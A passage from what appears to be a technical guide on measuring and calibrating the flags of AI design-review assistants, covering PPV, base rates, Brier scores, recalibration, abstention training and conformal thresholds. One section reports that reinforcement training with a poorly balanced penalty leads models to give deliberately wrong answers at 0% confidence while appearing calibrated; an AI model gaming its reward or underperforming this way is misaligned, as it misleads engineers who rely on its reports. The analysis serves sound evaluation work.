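How a product presents the drawing to the model also matters. In *LED-BENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on large-format drawings, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 53% of the answers completely right. When they supplied four overlapping crops along with the image of the whole sheet, the average score of four models rose from 36% to 49%. Training matters too. On Kou and colleagues' anomaly-detection questions for mechanical drawings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78%, while a small model they had trained on similar questions scored 87%. A buyer therefore can't infer an assistant's error rate from the name of the model it uses.

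The newest evidence on finding faults unprompted comes from software. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 code patches. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Depending on the model and effort setting, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, so a test has to use the setting the engineers will get.

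Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check for something that wasn't in the original request. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect and accepted the patch anyway. A design assistant can likewise notice that two dimensions are inconsistent and decide not to flag them. If a team logs such findings during testing, it can tell whether the assistant missed a problem or noticed it and misjudged its importance.

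### Why a benchmark score is not a PPV

A score of 79 on *AEC-Bench* is an average of credit for answers, which is different from the share of flags that are correct. Some benchmarks do report that share, usually under the name "precision", but it applies only to the benchmark's own mix of defective and sound items. The formula shows why:

PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, s is the share of defects flagged and f is the share of sound items flagged. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches (s = 55%) and 2 of the 35 correct ones (f = 6%). With s and f held constant, the PPV of its rejections depends on where the patches come from.

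| Source of the items | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| The test sample | 61% | 94% |
| Django patches that pass the usual tests, as estimated by Shen and colleagues | 17% | 66% |
| A package like the worked example | 4% | 28% |

Benchmarks contain far more defects than most real packages. For 126 of the 160 tasks that Mushkani and colleagues used, the reference answer was "defective", so a checker that gave that answer every time would have been right 79% of the time.

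A firm can estimate its own base rate by having engineers thoroughly check a random sample of items from recent packages. Old review comments give too low a figure because reviewers missed some defects. The sample should cover each review stage separately. The share of defects flagged may also fall at later stages, since a defect that survives three rounds of review is probably harder to see than one caught in the first.

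### How far to trust the numbers

In the worked package, 32 of the 80 flags were correct. Another package of the same kind would give a somewhat different result by chance. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 80) = 0.107,

or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere between 29% and 51%. A rival product that got 45% of its 80 flags right would not have shown that it was better. To reduce the margin to five points, the team would need about 370 flags.

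Small numbers of sound items cause even more trouble. The 2 wrong rejections out of 35 sound items are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. At a base rate of 4%, that range alone puts the PPV of Opus 5.5's rejections somewhere between 11% and 59%. Finding no wrong rejections in a small sample can also be misleading. One of the models reviewing scientific code rejected none of the 69 harmless changes, but a reviewer that wrongly rejects 4% of sound items would get the same result about one time in 17. In the worked package, a 4% rate would produce 38 false flags.

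These margins assume that the items are independent, but items from one project rarely are, because they share a drafter, a set of symbols and often the same mistake. When Mushkani and colleagues replaced some of the whole-page images in the packet with close-ups of one page, accuracy rose by 10.6 points on six projects but fell by 4.1 points on 23 others, though the drop could have been due to chance. A team learns more from a few items in each of 30 projects than from hundreds of items in three projects.

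### Splitting the results by defect class

An average can hide a class of defect that the assistant rarely detects. The callout task in *AEC-Bench* included two defects that an agent could catch from the text alone and ten that required it to see what the callout pointed to. The four models averaged a score of 100 on the first group and 5 on the second. Accuracy can also vary with the type of drawing. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) describes software that locates components on structural plans. When it reported an opening, it was right 96% of the time overall but only 77% on drawings of atriums.

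Suppose that the worked package divides into items the assistant can check from text and items that require it to interpret the linework.

| | Text | Linework | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Defects | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| False flags | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| PPV | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The assistant's PPV is 40% overall, but 70% for text flags and 10% for linework flags. An engineer who learns from the text flags that the assistant is usually right will trust the linework flags too much, and one who starts with the linework flags will probably end up ignoring both kinds. Hiding the linework flags would remove 36 of the 48 false flags and lose 4 of the 32 correct ones.

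### Whether to show the flags at all

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon proposed a threshold that can guide this decision. They suggested that an aid less than 70–75% reliable may be worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75%, or a d′ of 1.35, and adds that people may keep relying on a less reliable aid when they would do better to ignore it.

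Reliability here means the share of all items the aid judges correctly, including those it correctly leaves unflagged, so the 75% threshold should not be compared with a PPV. The assistant in the worked package has a PPV of only 40%, but it judges 944 of the 1,000 items correctly, which is a reliability of 94%. Reliability is also a poor measure when defects are rare, because an assistant that flagged nothing in this package would score 96%. The d′ is more informative. A reliability of 75% corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 if the aid is right on 75% of the targets and 75% of everything else, since z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 1.35. On the linework items, the assistant is right 92% of the time, but its d′ of 1.2 is below the 1.35 threshold.

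The evidence only partly supports the threshold. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, students sorted shapes alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. The 50% aid, no better than a coin toss, slowed them down but did not make them significantly less accurate than working alone. They could see the shape and got feedback after every trial, so the bad advice was easy to discount. An engineer can look at the drawing too, but seldom gets such prompt feedback, especially on misses.

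People can also make poor use of an accurate aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people had an aid with a d′ of 3, well above the threshold, but combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. The threshold is best used as a warning that a class of flags may do harm, and a class that clears it still needs a trial with engineers.

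The first step for the linework flags is to collect more data. The assistant found four of ten defects, which is compatible with a d′ anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the team can't yet tell whether its d′ is above or below the threshold. Seeding another 50 linework defects would narrow that range considerably. Even at a d′ of 1.2, the flags are informative, because a flagged item has a 10% chance of being defective, compared with 2% for linework items in general. Whether checking ten flags to find one defect is worthwhile depends on how serious linework defects are. If the d′ stays low with more data, the safer default is to hide the linework flags, tell engineers that the assistant does not cover linework, and show the flags again only if a trial finds that engineers catch more defects with them than without.

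## Getting a confidence figure that matches the error rate

A team might find from a test set that 70% of the assistant's text flags and 10% of its linework flags are real, and print those percentages on the flags. A separate figure for each flag is more useful if it is accurate, because flags of the same class differ. One may rest on two clearly printed dimensions that disagree, and another on a smudge. Developers can produce such a figure in several ways, but engineers can seldom read the raw number as the percentage chance that the flag is real.

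### Where the figure comes from

Asking the model for a percentage along with its verdict takes less computation than any other method, because it adds only a few words of output. It also works with any model, including those that a vendor can use only through a commercial interface. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) waited until a model had written some code, then asked in a separate call for one figure on whether the code worked and another on whether it was secure. They warn that a stated figure may reflect habits of language more than real uncertainty.

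Some evidence for this comes from models that read images. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers varied parts of a model's written reasoning and checked whether its stated confidence changed. The model's confidence in its reading of the image changed negligibly in roughly 64–73% of cases. A confidence figure that stays the same in this way may reflect how hard such images usually are, but an engineer can't use it to tell whether the model misread a particular image.

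Developers can also use the probabilities that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. One option is to average the probabilities of the tokens in the verdict. Another, known as P(True), is to show the model its own flag, ask whether it is correct, and compare the raw scores for the words "True" and "False":

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for True − score for False)).

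If the score for "True" is higher by 2, the confidence is 88%. P(True) requires one short extra call, but not every provider gives access to the scores. Averaging has a different problem with models that reason before they answer. Their reasoning already contains the verdict by the time they write it, so the tokens look almost certain. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the averaged figure was off by 36 percentage points. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method compared, so it can be useful for sorting even when the percentage is inaccurate.

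A third approach is to run the same review several times and count how often each flag appears. If seven out of ten runs report a flag, its confidence figure is 70%, but ten runs take ten times the compute of one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a lighter version on 4,326 factual questions, using three calls for each. A model answered twice, a third call checked whether the answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the questions, and right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

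Agreement between runs is misleading when every run makes the same mistake. This can happen in DRCY, where all the runs share one datasheet extraction. To catch such errors, the developer has to repeat the extraction as well as the judging, for example from a fresh crop of the drawing.

A second model can check the first model's answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained an adapted copy of Qwen3-14B as a checker, using 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong. On new questions from the same collection, the checker gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for P(True). Training three versions took less than two hours in total. For a design firm, the main expense would be marking the 8,000 examples. A checker built from the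 same model may also fail to detect some of the original model's errors.

A deterministic program can check some flags, for instance by adding up a chain of dimensions. It returns only pass or fail, but the team can calculate a percentage from the rule's record. If 57 of the last 60 flags from a rule were real, the next one has about a 95% chance of being real. Such a check takes almost no computing time, but somebody has to write it in advance, and it gives a wrong result if the software misread the dimensions.

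### When the checking tool gives a false all-clear

Many assistants pass rule-check results to a language model, which makes the final judgement. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those results are wrong. They asked models to audit C and C++ functions using notes from a checking tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. When the notes wrongly listed a missing safeguard as present, deepseek-chat found 64% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 75% when the notes were true. Across the eleven model configurations, the effect ranged from none to a loss of 19 percentage points.

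False alarms harmed accuracy much less than false assurances did. When a note claimed that a safeguard was missing from a repaired function, accuracy never fell significantly and sometimes rose, because the models looked for the safeguard in the code and found it. They disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

A design review tool might misread 2500 as 2300, find that the dimensions add up and report no problem. If the model accepts that report, the engineer sees neither a flag nor a confidence figure to question. In Liu and Gao's study, prompt instructions did not reliably stop models from accepting such false assurances. Checking each of the tool's claims against the code in a separate call, and showing the model which claims had failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for deepseek-chat. For another model the gain was half as large and could have been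 due to chance. Design assistants probably need the same separate check, especially on items a tool has cleared.

### Measuring calibration on the 80 flags

Suppose that the assistant labels 40 of the worked package's 80 flags "90%" and the other 40 "60%".

| Stated confidence | Flags | Real defects | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 40 points |

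A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that turned out to be real on the vertical. For a calibrated assistant, the points lie on the diagonal. This assistant's points, (90%, 60%) and (60%, 20%), are well below the diagonal, so it is overconfident at both levels.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between stated confidence and the share real, weighted by the number of flags in each group:

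ECE = (40/80) × 0.30 + (40/80) × 0.40 = 0.35.

The Brier score works flag by flag. It counts a real defect as 1 and a false flag as 0, and averages the squared difference between that outcome and the stated confidence:

Brier = [24 × (0.9 − 1)² + 16 × (0.9 − 0)² + 8 × (0.6 − 1)² + 32 × (0.6 − 0)²] / 80 = 26/80 = 0.325.

Lower is better for both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. If the team relabels the groups "60%" and "20%", the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. Labelling all 80 flags "40%" would also give an ECE of 0, but a Brier score of 0.24, because a single label doesn't show which flags are more likely to be real. The ECE doesn't measure that loss of information.

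The ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the flags. An assistant might state 20% confidence on flags that are real 60% of the time, and 60% confidence on an equal number that are real 20% of the time. If the evaluator groups the flags by stated confidence, the ECE is 0.40. If the evaluator puts them all in one group, the average confidence and the share of real flags are both 40%, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score, which needs no grouping, is 0.36. A small sample inflates the ECE. With two groups of 40 flags, a perfectly calibrated assistant would show an ECE of about 0.06 by chance.

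Neither measure isolates wrong flags with high confidence, which are the errors most likely to mislead an engineer. Siddiq and colleagues report these as the "False Trust" rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and have a stated confidence of at least 80%. In the package, this rate is 16/80, or 20%, before relabelling and zero afterwards.

### How well recent models do

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, with a percentage for each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books and facts that the models had no way of knowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25%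 would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so switching to a smaller, cheaper model may make a vendor's confidence figures worse even if accuracy barely drops. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones and may well be better calibrated, although Flash-Lite was one of the most recent models in the test. These scores can't be compared with the 0.20 for the 80 flags, because the Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on calibration.

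More recent models can rank their chances on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving and state its probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time.

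In work closer to engineering, Siddiq and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on secure code and found all three overconfident. Calibration was worse on real repositories, where the code depends on other files, than on self-contained tasks. The amount of overconfidence is probably out of date for newer models, but the difference between the two settings is still a warning for design review, since a drawing package is full of references to other sheets. A vendor's calibration figure for single sheets may overstate how well calibrated the assistant is on a whole package.

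### Recalibrating on your own flags

Recalibration converts the figure an assistant produces into one that matches the record. The team collects flags with their stated confidence, has engineers determine which are real, and fits a conversion. In the example, it would replace "90%" with "60%" and "60%" with "20%". This method is called histogram binning, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it alongside temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, and Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve:

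recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)),

where z is the raw score, such as the difference between "True" and "False" in P(True), and α and β are two numbers fitted to the record. With only two numbers to fit, Platt scaling needs less data than a table with many groups.

The team has to test the conversion on flags it did not use for fitting. The new labels' Brier score of 0.20 was measured on the same 80 flags that produced them, so the result on the next package will probably be somewhat worse. Terven and colleagues fitted the curve to 500 answers and tested it on 1,784 others, where the Brier score of P(True) improved from 0.314 to 0.189. The ranking did not change, because the curve adjusts the scores without altering their order. If an assistant gives real defects and false flags much the same scores, recalibration can only correct the confidence figures by moving them all close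 to the overall proportion of flags that are real defects.

Recalibrating all flags together can give a confidence figure that is badly wrong for each class. The package has 40 text flags, 28 of them real, and 40 linework flags, 4 of them real. If the assistant labels them all "90%", recalibrating them together changes the label to "40%", which matches the overall share of real flags, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But 40% is 30 points too low for text flags and 30 points too high for linework flags. Recalibrating each class separately gives 70% for text and 10% for linework, and lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

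Separate conversions leave less data for each one. If 4 of 40 linework flags are real defects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. A team with a dozen defect classes may have only a few flags in some of them, and would do better to combine classes that the assistant checks in a similar way, such as all those that require following a line.

### Why recalibration fails on a new kind of project

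A conversion fitted on one set of projects assumes that the next project resembles them. The share of defective items may differ even when the assistant works exactly as before. In that case, the team can correct the figure using odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a defect in the new package / odds of a defect in the old one).

The odds that an item has a defect are 40/960 in the package with 40 defects in 1,000 items and 10/990 in a nearly finished one with 10, so they fall by a factor of about 0.24. A flag's odds fall by the same factor. A flag with a well-calibrated 60% confidence in the first package has odds of 1.5, which become 0.36 in the second, or a 27% chance of a real defect. A 20% flag drops to about 6%. If the team fitted the conversion at an earlier stage, an engineer who sees "60%" at the 95 percent review may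 therefore be looking at a flag that is more likely false than real.

This correction does not help if the assistant itself performs differently, for instance because another firm uses unfamiliar symbols. Terven and colleagues measured this effect by fitting their curve on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, and having the system answer only if its recalibrated confidence exceeded 65%. On new TriviaQA questions, 77% of the answers it gave were right, but on another set, NQ-Open, only 37% were. Part of that gap may come from the automatic grading, which rejected some correct answers in both sets. In a similar test with smaller models, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied a conversion fitted on TriviaQA to another set, PopQA. At a 75% threshold, the conversion did worse than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

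Both experiments switched between sets of short factual questions in English, which seems a smaller change than going from apartment buildings to a hospital. Until engineers have judged a sample of flags from the new kind of project, the team has no evidence that the old conversion applies. The same is true when the vendor changes the underlying model or its settings.

### Training a model to state its true chances

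Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence isn't penalised. Damani and colleagues added a penalty to this score based on the Brier score.

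Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.24 for stating 60%. The difference has to be squared because the plain difference would average 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1. Training would then teach the model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

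A model trained with only a Brier penalty can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this. If the model honestly states its chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should give its best answer.

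The balance between the correctness reward and the Brier penalty matters. If the developer doubles the penalty, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores higher on hard questions. Tan and colleagues also observed this on a set of questions with some of the source texts removed. Accuracy on the hard ones was 10% with the doubled penalty, compared with 21% when they rewarded only correctness. An assistant trained this way might deliberately give wrong answers about difficult linework and still appear well calibrated.

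Damani and colleagues used the balanced reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets. The table compares the ECE.

| Method | HotpotQA | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Training for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
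| The same, with a separate model trained to judge confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Training for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same with both kinds of training, 63.0% and 62.1%, so improving calibration barely reduced accuracy. But the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on questions unlike the training data. That is much better than the original model's 0.40, but only slightly better than the 0.24 from using a separate model to judge confidence. An average error of 21 points would be enough to mislead an engineer reading a flag marked "80%".

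### Separate confidence for reading and judging

For drawings, it would help to know whether the assistant's uncertainty is about its reading of the drawing or its judgement of the design. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to state a separate confidence for each. They had no record of which readings were correct, so they estimated correctness from the model's behaviour. They masked most of the image and measured how much the model's description changed, reasoning that a description that stays the same cannot depend much on the image. They also measured how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over possible next words. Training rewarded high confidence in the reading when masking changed the description a lot and the probabilities were concentrated on a few words.

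After training on 12,000 general visual questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) across 13 tests of visual reasoning fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.401 to 0.071 for an 8-billion-parameter model. ECE was higher on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic disciplines, at 0.335 for the smaller model and 0.220 for the larger one. None of the 13 tests involves reviewing engineering drawings.

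The method combines the two figures with a harmonic mean, which falls closer to the lower one. For the flag with a 95% chance of a correct reading and a 60% chance of a correct judgement, the harmonic mean is 74%, but the chance that both are correct is 57%. Training adjusts the combined figure to match accuracy, so the separate figures need not be true probabilities. A developer would have to check each against a record before showing it to engineers.

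There is also some doubt about what the training achieved. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested the 8-billion-parameter model and found that its confidence in its reading of the image was even less sensitive to changes in the written reasoning than before training. Confidence barely changed in 70–79% of cases, up from 64–73%. The model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which improves calibration on average, without learning to notice when it has misread a particular image.

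### Training a model to abstain

A model can also learn to abstain when its chances are poor. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0, then an assistant with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) for answering. This is positive only when p > t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold t of 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%. The right threshold for each kind of defect depends on how much harm its misses and false flags cause.

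Tan and colleagues show that averaging the abstention reward over many thresholds gives a reward for stating confidence honestly. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a model that states confidence c, and so answers at every threshold below c, receives 1 − (1 − c)² when it is right and −c² when it is wrong. This is the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues use. A developer can therefore train for calibrated confidence once and choose thresholds later, or train directly for one threshold.

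Putting the scoring rule in the prompt is much easier, but models follow it poorly. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how each answer would be scored. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four did worse than if they had always abstained. In Moon's experiments with smaller open models, adding the instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed that rate by less than one percentage point.

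Training has a stronger effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics problems with various penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 10 points, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. The share it got right also fell from 89% to about 63%, so it lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if the two are about equal.

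Raising the penalty further can destroy the skill. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 points abstained on everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps explain this with experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially got about 70% of school mathematics problems right. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model passed that threshold within 40 training steps and kept answering 94% of the problems. When the threshold was 90%, its accuracy reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering within 80 steps. In both cases, the model learned to do nearly the same thing on every problem. A developer who looked only at the average score might not notice that the model never learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

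The training signal can also vanish. In the method Terven and colleagues used, the program compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others' average. If none of the responses is an abstention, changing the threshold lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. Their twelve training runs gave inconsistent results. On average, none of the four variants scored as well as the original model with P(True) recalibrated on 500 answers, and the separately trained checker did better still. The training runs took almost 24 hours of computing, compared with under two for the checkers. Recalibration is the sensible place to start for a design firm that has a few hundred judged flags and cannot retrain the vendor's model.

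## Deciding when to flag, when to stay silent and when to say "not checked"

Suppose an assistant's confidence figures are accurate, and it gives a dimension a 2% chance of being a defect. Whether it should flag the dimension depends on two costs. Checking a flag takes, say, $25 of an engineer's time, and a defect that survives review costs $2,000 to fix later. A flag is worthwhile when

chance of a defect × cost of missing it > cost of checking.

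The threshold is therefore 25/2,000, or 1.25%, and the dimension deserves a flag.

The threshold for flagging an item falls as the cost of a miss rises, from 25% for a misnumbered detail that costs $100 to sort out to 0.125% for a circuit board error that costs $20,000. In the worked package, even the items that the assistant read and left unflagged have a 0.7% chance of being defective, so at $20,000 per miss the rule would have it flag all 1,000 items. That amounts to asking the engineer to review the whole package by hand, and the assistant would do better to ask for that in one sentence.

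The rule also assumes that engineers miss every defect the assistant doesn't flag. If an engineer searches the package and finds 60% of the unflagged defects, leaving out the flag for a defect costs only $800 on average. If each flag still adds a $25 check, the threshold rises to about 3.1%. It stays at 1.25% for an engineer who never looks beyond the flags, so the dimension with a 2% chance of a defect is worth flagging only for that engineer.

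### When more flags catch fewer defects

Suppose the developer applies the 1.25% threshold and the assistant flags another 200 items, each with a 2% chance of being defective. About four of them would be defective. Engineers who used to check nearly every flag may now check only half.

| | 80 flags | 280 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects flagged | 32 | 36 |
| PPV | 40% | 13% |
| Share of flags that engineers check (illustrative) | 90% | 50% |
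| Checks made | 72 | 140 |
| Cost of checking | $1,800 | $3,500 |
| Defects caught | 28.8 | 18 |

The engineers do almost twice as much checking but catch 11 fewer defects. The 90% and 50% checking rates are invented, although operators do respond less to alarms that are often false. With these costs, the extra flags pay for themselves only if engineers still check at least 86% of all flags. If that share drops to 50%, the original 80 flags are worth about $24,800 less, which is $124 for each of the 200 extra flags, or five times the cost of a check. The rule does not count this loss.

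An experiment on financial advice somewhat supports the idea that people accept advice more readily when they get less of it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes how 455 people made eight financial decisions, on topics such as credit cards and retirement plans. One group received AI advice every time, while the other received none on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended something other than what the participant had picked. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those used to constant advice accepted 38.2% of these recommendations, and those used to selective advice accepted 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with selective advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

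All the advice was sound, so better advice doesn't explain the result. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. However, when one group got no advice, the AI urged the other group to switch whatever they had chosen, even from one good option to another. This may have irritated confident participants more than the amount of advice did. Experienced engineers probably resemble those participants, so they may pay more attention to each flag if there are fewer, but choosing a credit card is very different from checking a drawing.

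### Selective prediction

Computer scientists study the choice between answering and abstaining as selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against refusals to answer. A selective system has a model that gives a verdict and a selector that shows or withholds it, usually by comparing the model's confidence with a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system shows a verdict, and selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, also reduces risk. An evaluator draws a risk–coverage curve by plotting risk against coverage at every threshold.

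The trade-off between coverage and error depends heavily on which confidence score the selector uses. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for a small model, Qwen-7B, on multiple-choice science questions. When the selector let through 80% of the answers, 36.9% of those were wrong if it used the average token probability, and 27.1% if it used the model's check of its own answers. To bring the error rate down to 10%, the selector had to withhold more than 99% of the answers with token probability and 54% with self-checking. On another set of questions, self-checking reduced the error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%.

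A vendor can make almost any assistant look accurate by having it judge only the easy items. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares systems at the same coverage. When the coverage differs, a buyer can use a formula from Terven and colleagues:

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − threshold),

where the threshold is the lowest chance of being right at which a verdict is worth giving. At a threshold of 75%, a product that judges 80% of the items and gets 10% of those wrong scores 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.12. A product that judges half the items and gets 5% of those wrong scores 0.10, so it is less useful although its verdicts are more accurate.

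When defects are rare, counting all wrong verdicts equally can make abstaining look like a mistake. In the worked package, the assistant makes 56 errors on 1,000 items, a risk of 5.6%. If it abstains on the 50 items from the badly scanned sheet, which include two of its misses, it makes 54 errors on 950 items. The risk rises to 5.7% because calling the unread items sound is right 96% of the time. But at $2,000 per miss and $25 per false flag, errors cost $80 per item on that sheet and about $14 per item elsewhere. Teams should weight errors by cost when tuning abstention, or the assistant will learn to pass items it cannot read.

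### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use known cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Say a team wants the assistant to miss at most 10% of defects. The team runs the assistant on 40 known defects, the calibration set, and records each defect's score. It then sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, and the assistant flags every item that scores at least that much. If the next defect is of the same kind as the 40, its score is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the combined ranking. The assistant misses the defect only if its score is in one of the lowest four places, so the chance of a miss is 4/41, or 9.8%.

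The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it uses only their order. But it needs enough known defects. With eight, the assistant can meet a 10% limit only by flagging everything. Meeting a 1% limit without flagging everything takes at least 99.

Even with enough examples, the guarantee has three limits. It limits misses but not false flags, so a poor assistant may have to flag half the package to meet it. It holds on average over many calibration sets and new defects, so it can fail on a particular package. It also does not apply to each class of defect separately. In the worked package, the assistant misses 2 of the 30 text defects and 6 of the 10 linework defects, which is 20% overall. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by controlling the risk for each group. A firm that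 sets a separate threshold for each class needs enough known defects in every class.

The biggest difficulty is the assumption that new defects resemble those in the calibration set. Seeded and archived defects are probably easier to find than defects in live work, so a threshold based on them will probably miss more than 10% of live defects. As with recalibration, a new kind of project breaks the assumption. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the engineer can't see this from the output.

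### Three meanings of silence

In most research on selective prediction, the user sees either an answer or a notice that there is none. A design assistant that reports only defects gives neither for most of the package, so the engineer can't tell why an item wasn't flagged. The assistant may have checked the item and found it sound. It may never have checked it, because it doesn't do that kind of check or because a file was missing. Or it may have tried and been unable to tell, for example because a dimension was smudged.

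An engineer may well read all of these as "sound". But at a threshold of 1.25%, the only unflagged items worth checking are those on the unreadable sheet, which each have a 4% chance of a defect. One line naming the sheet would be enough to tell the engineer this. Flagging all 50 items on it would cut the PPV from 40% to 26% and give the engineer 50 flags with no evidence to judge.

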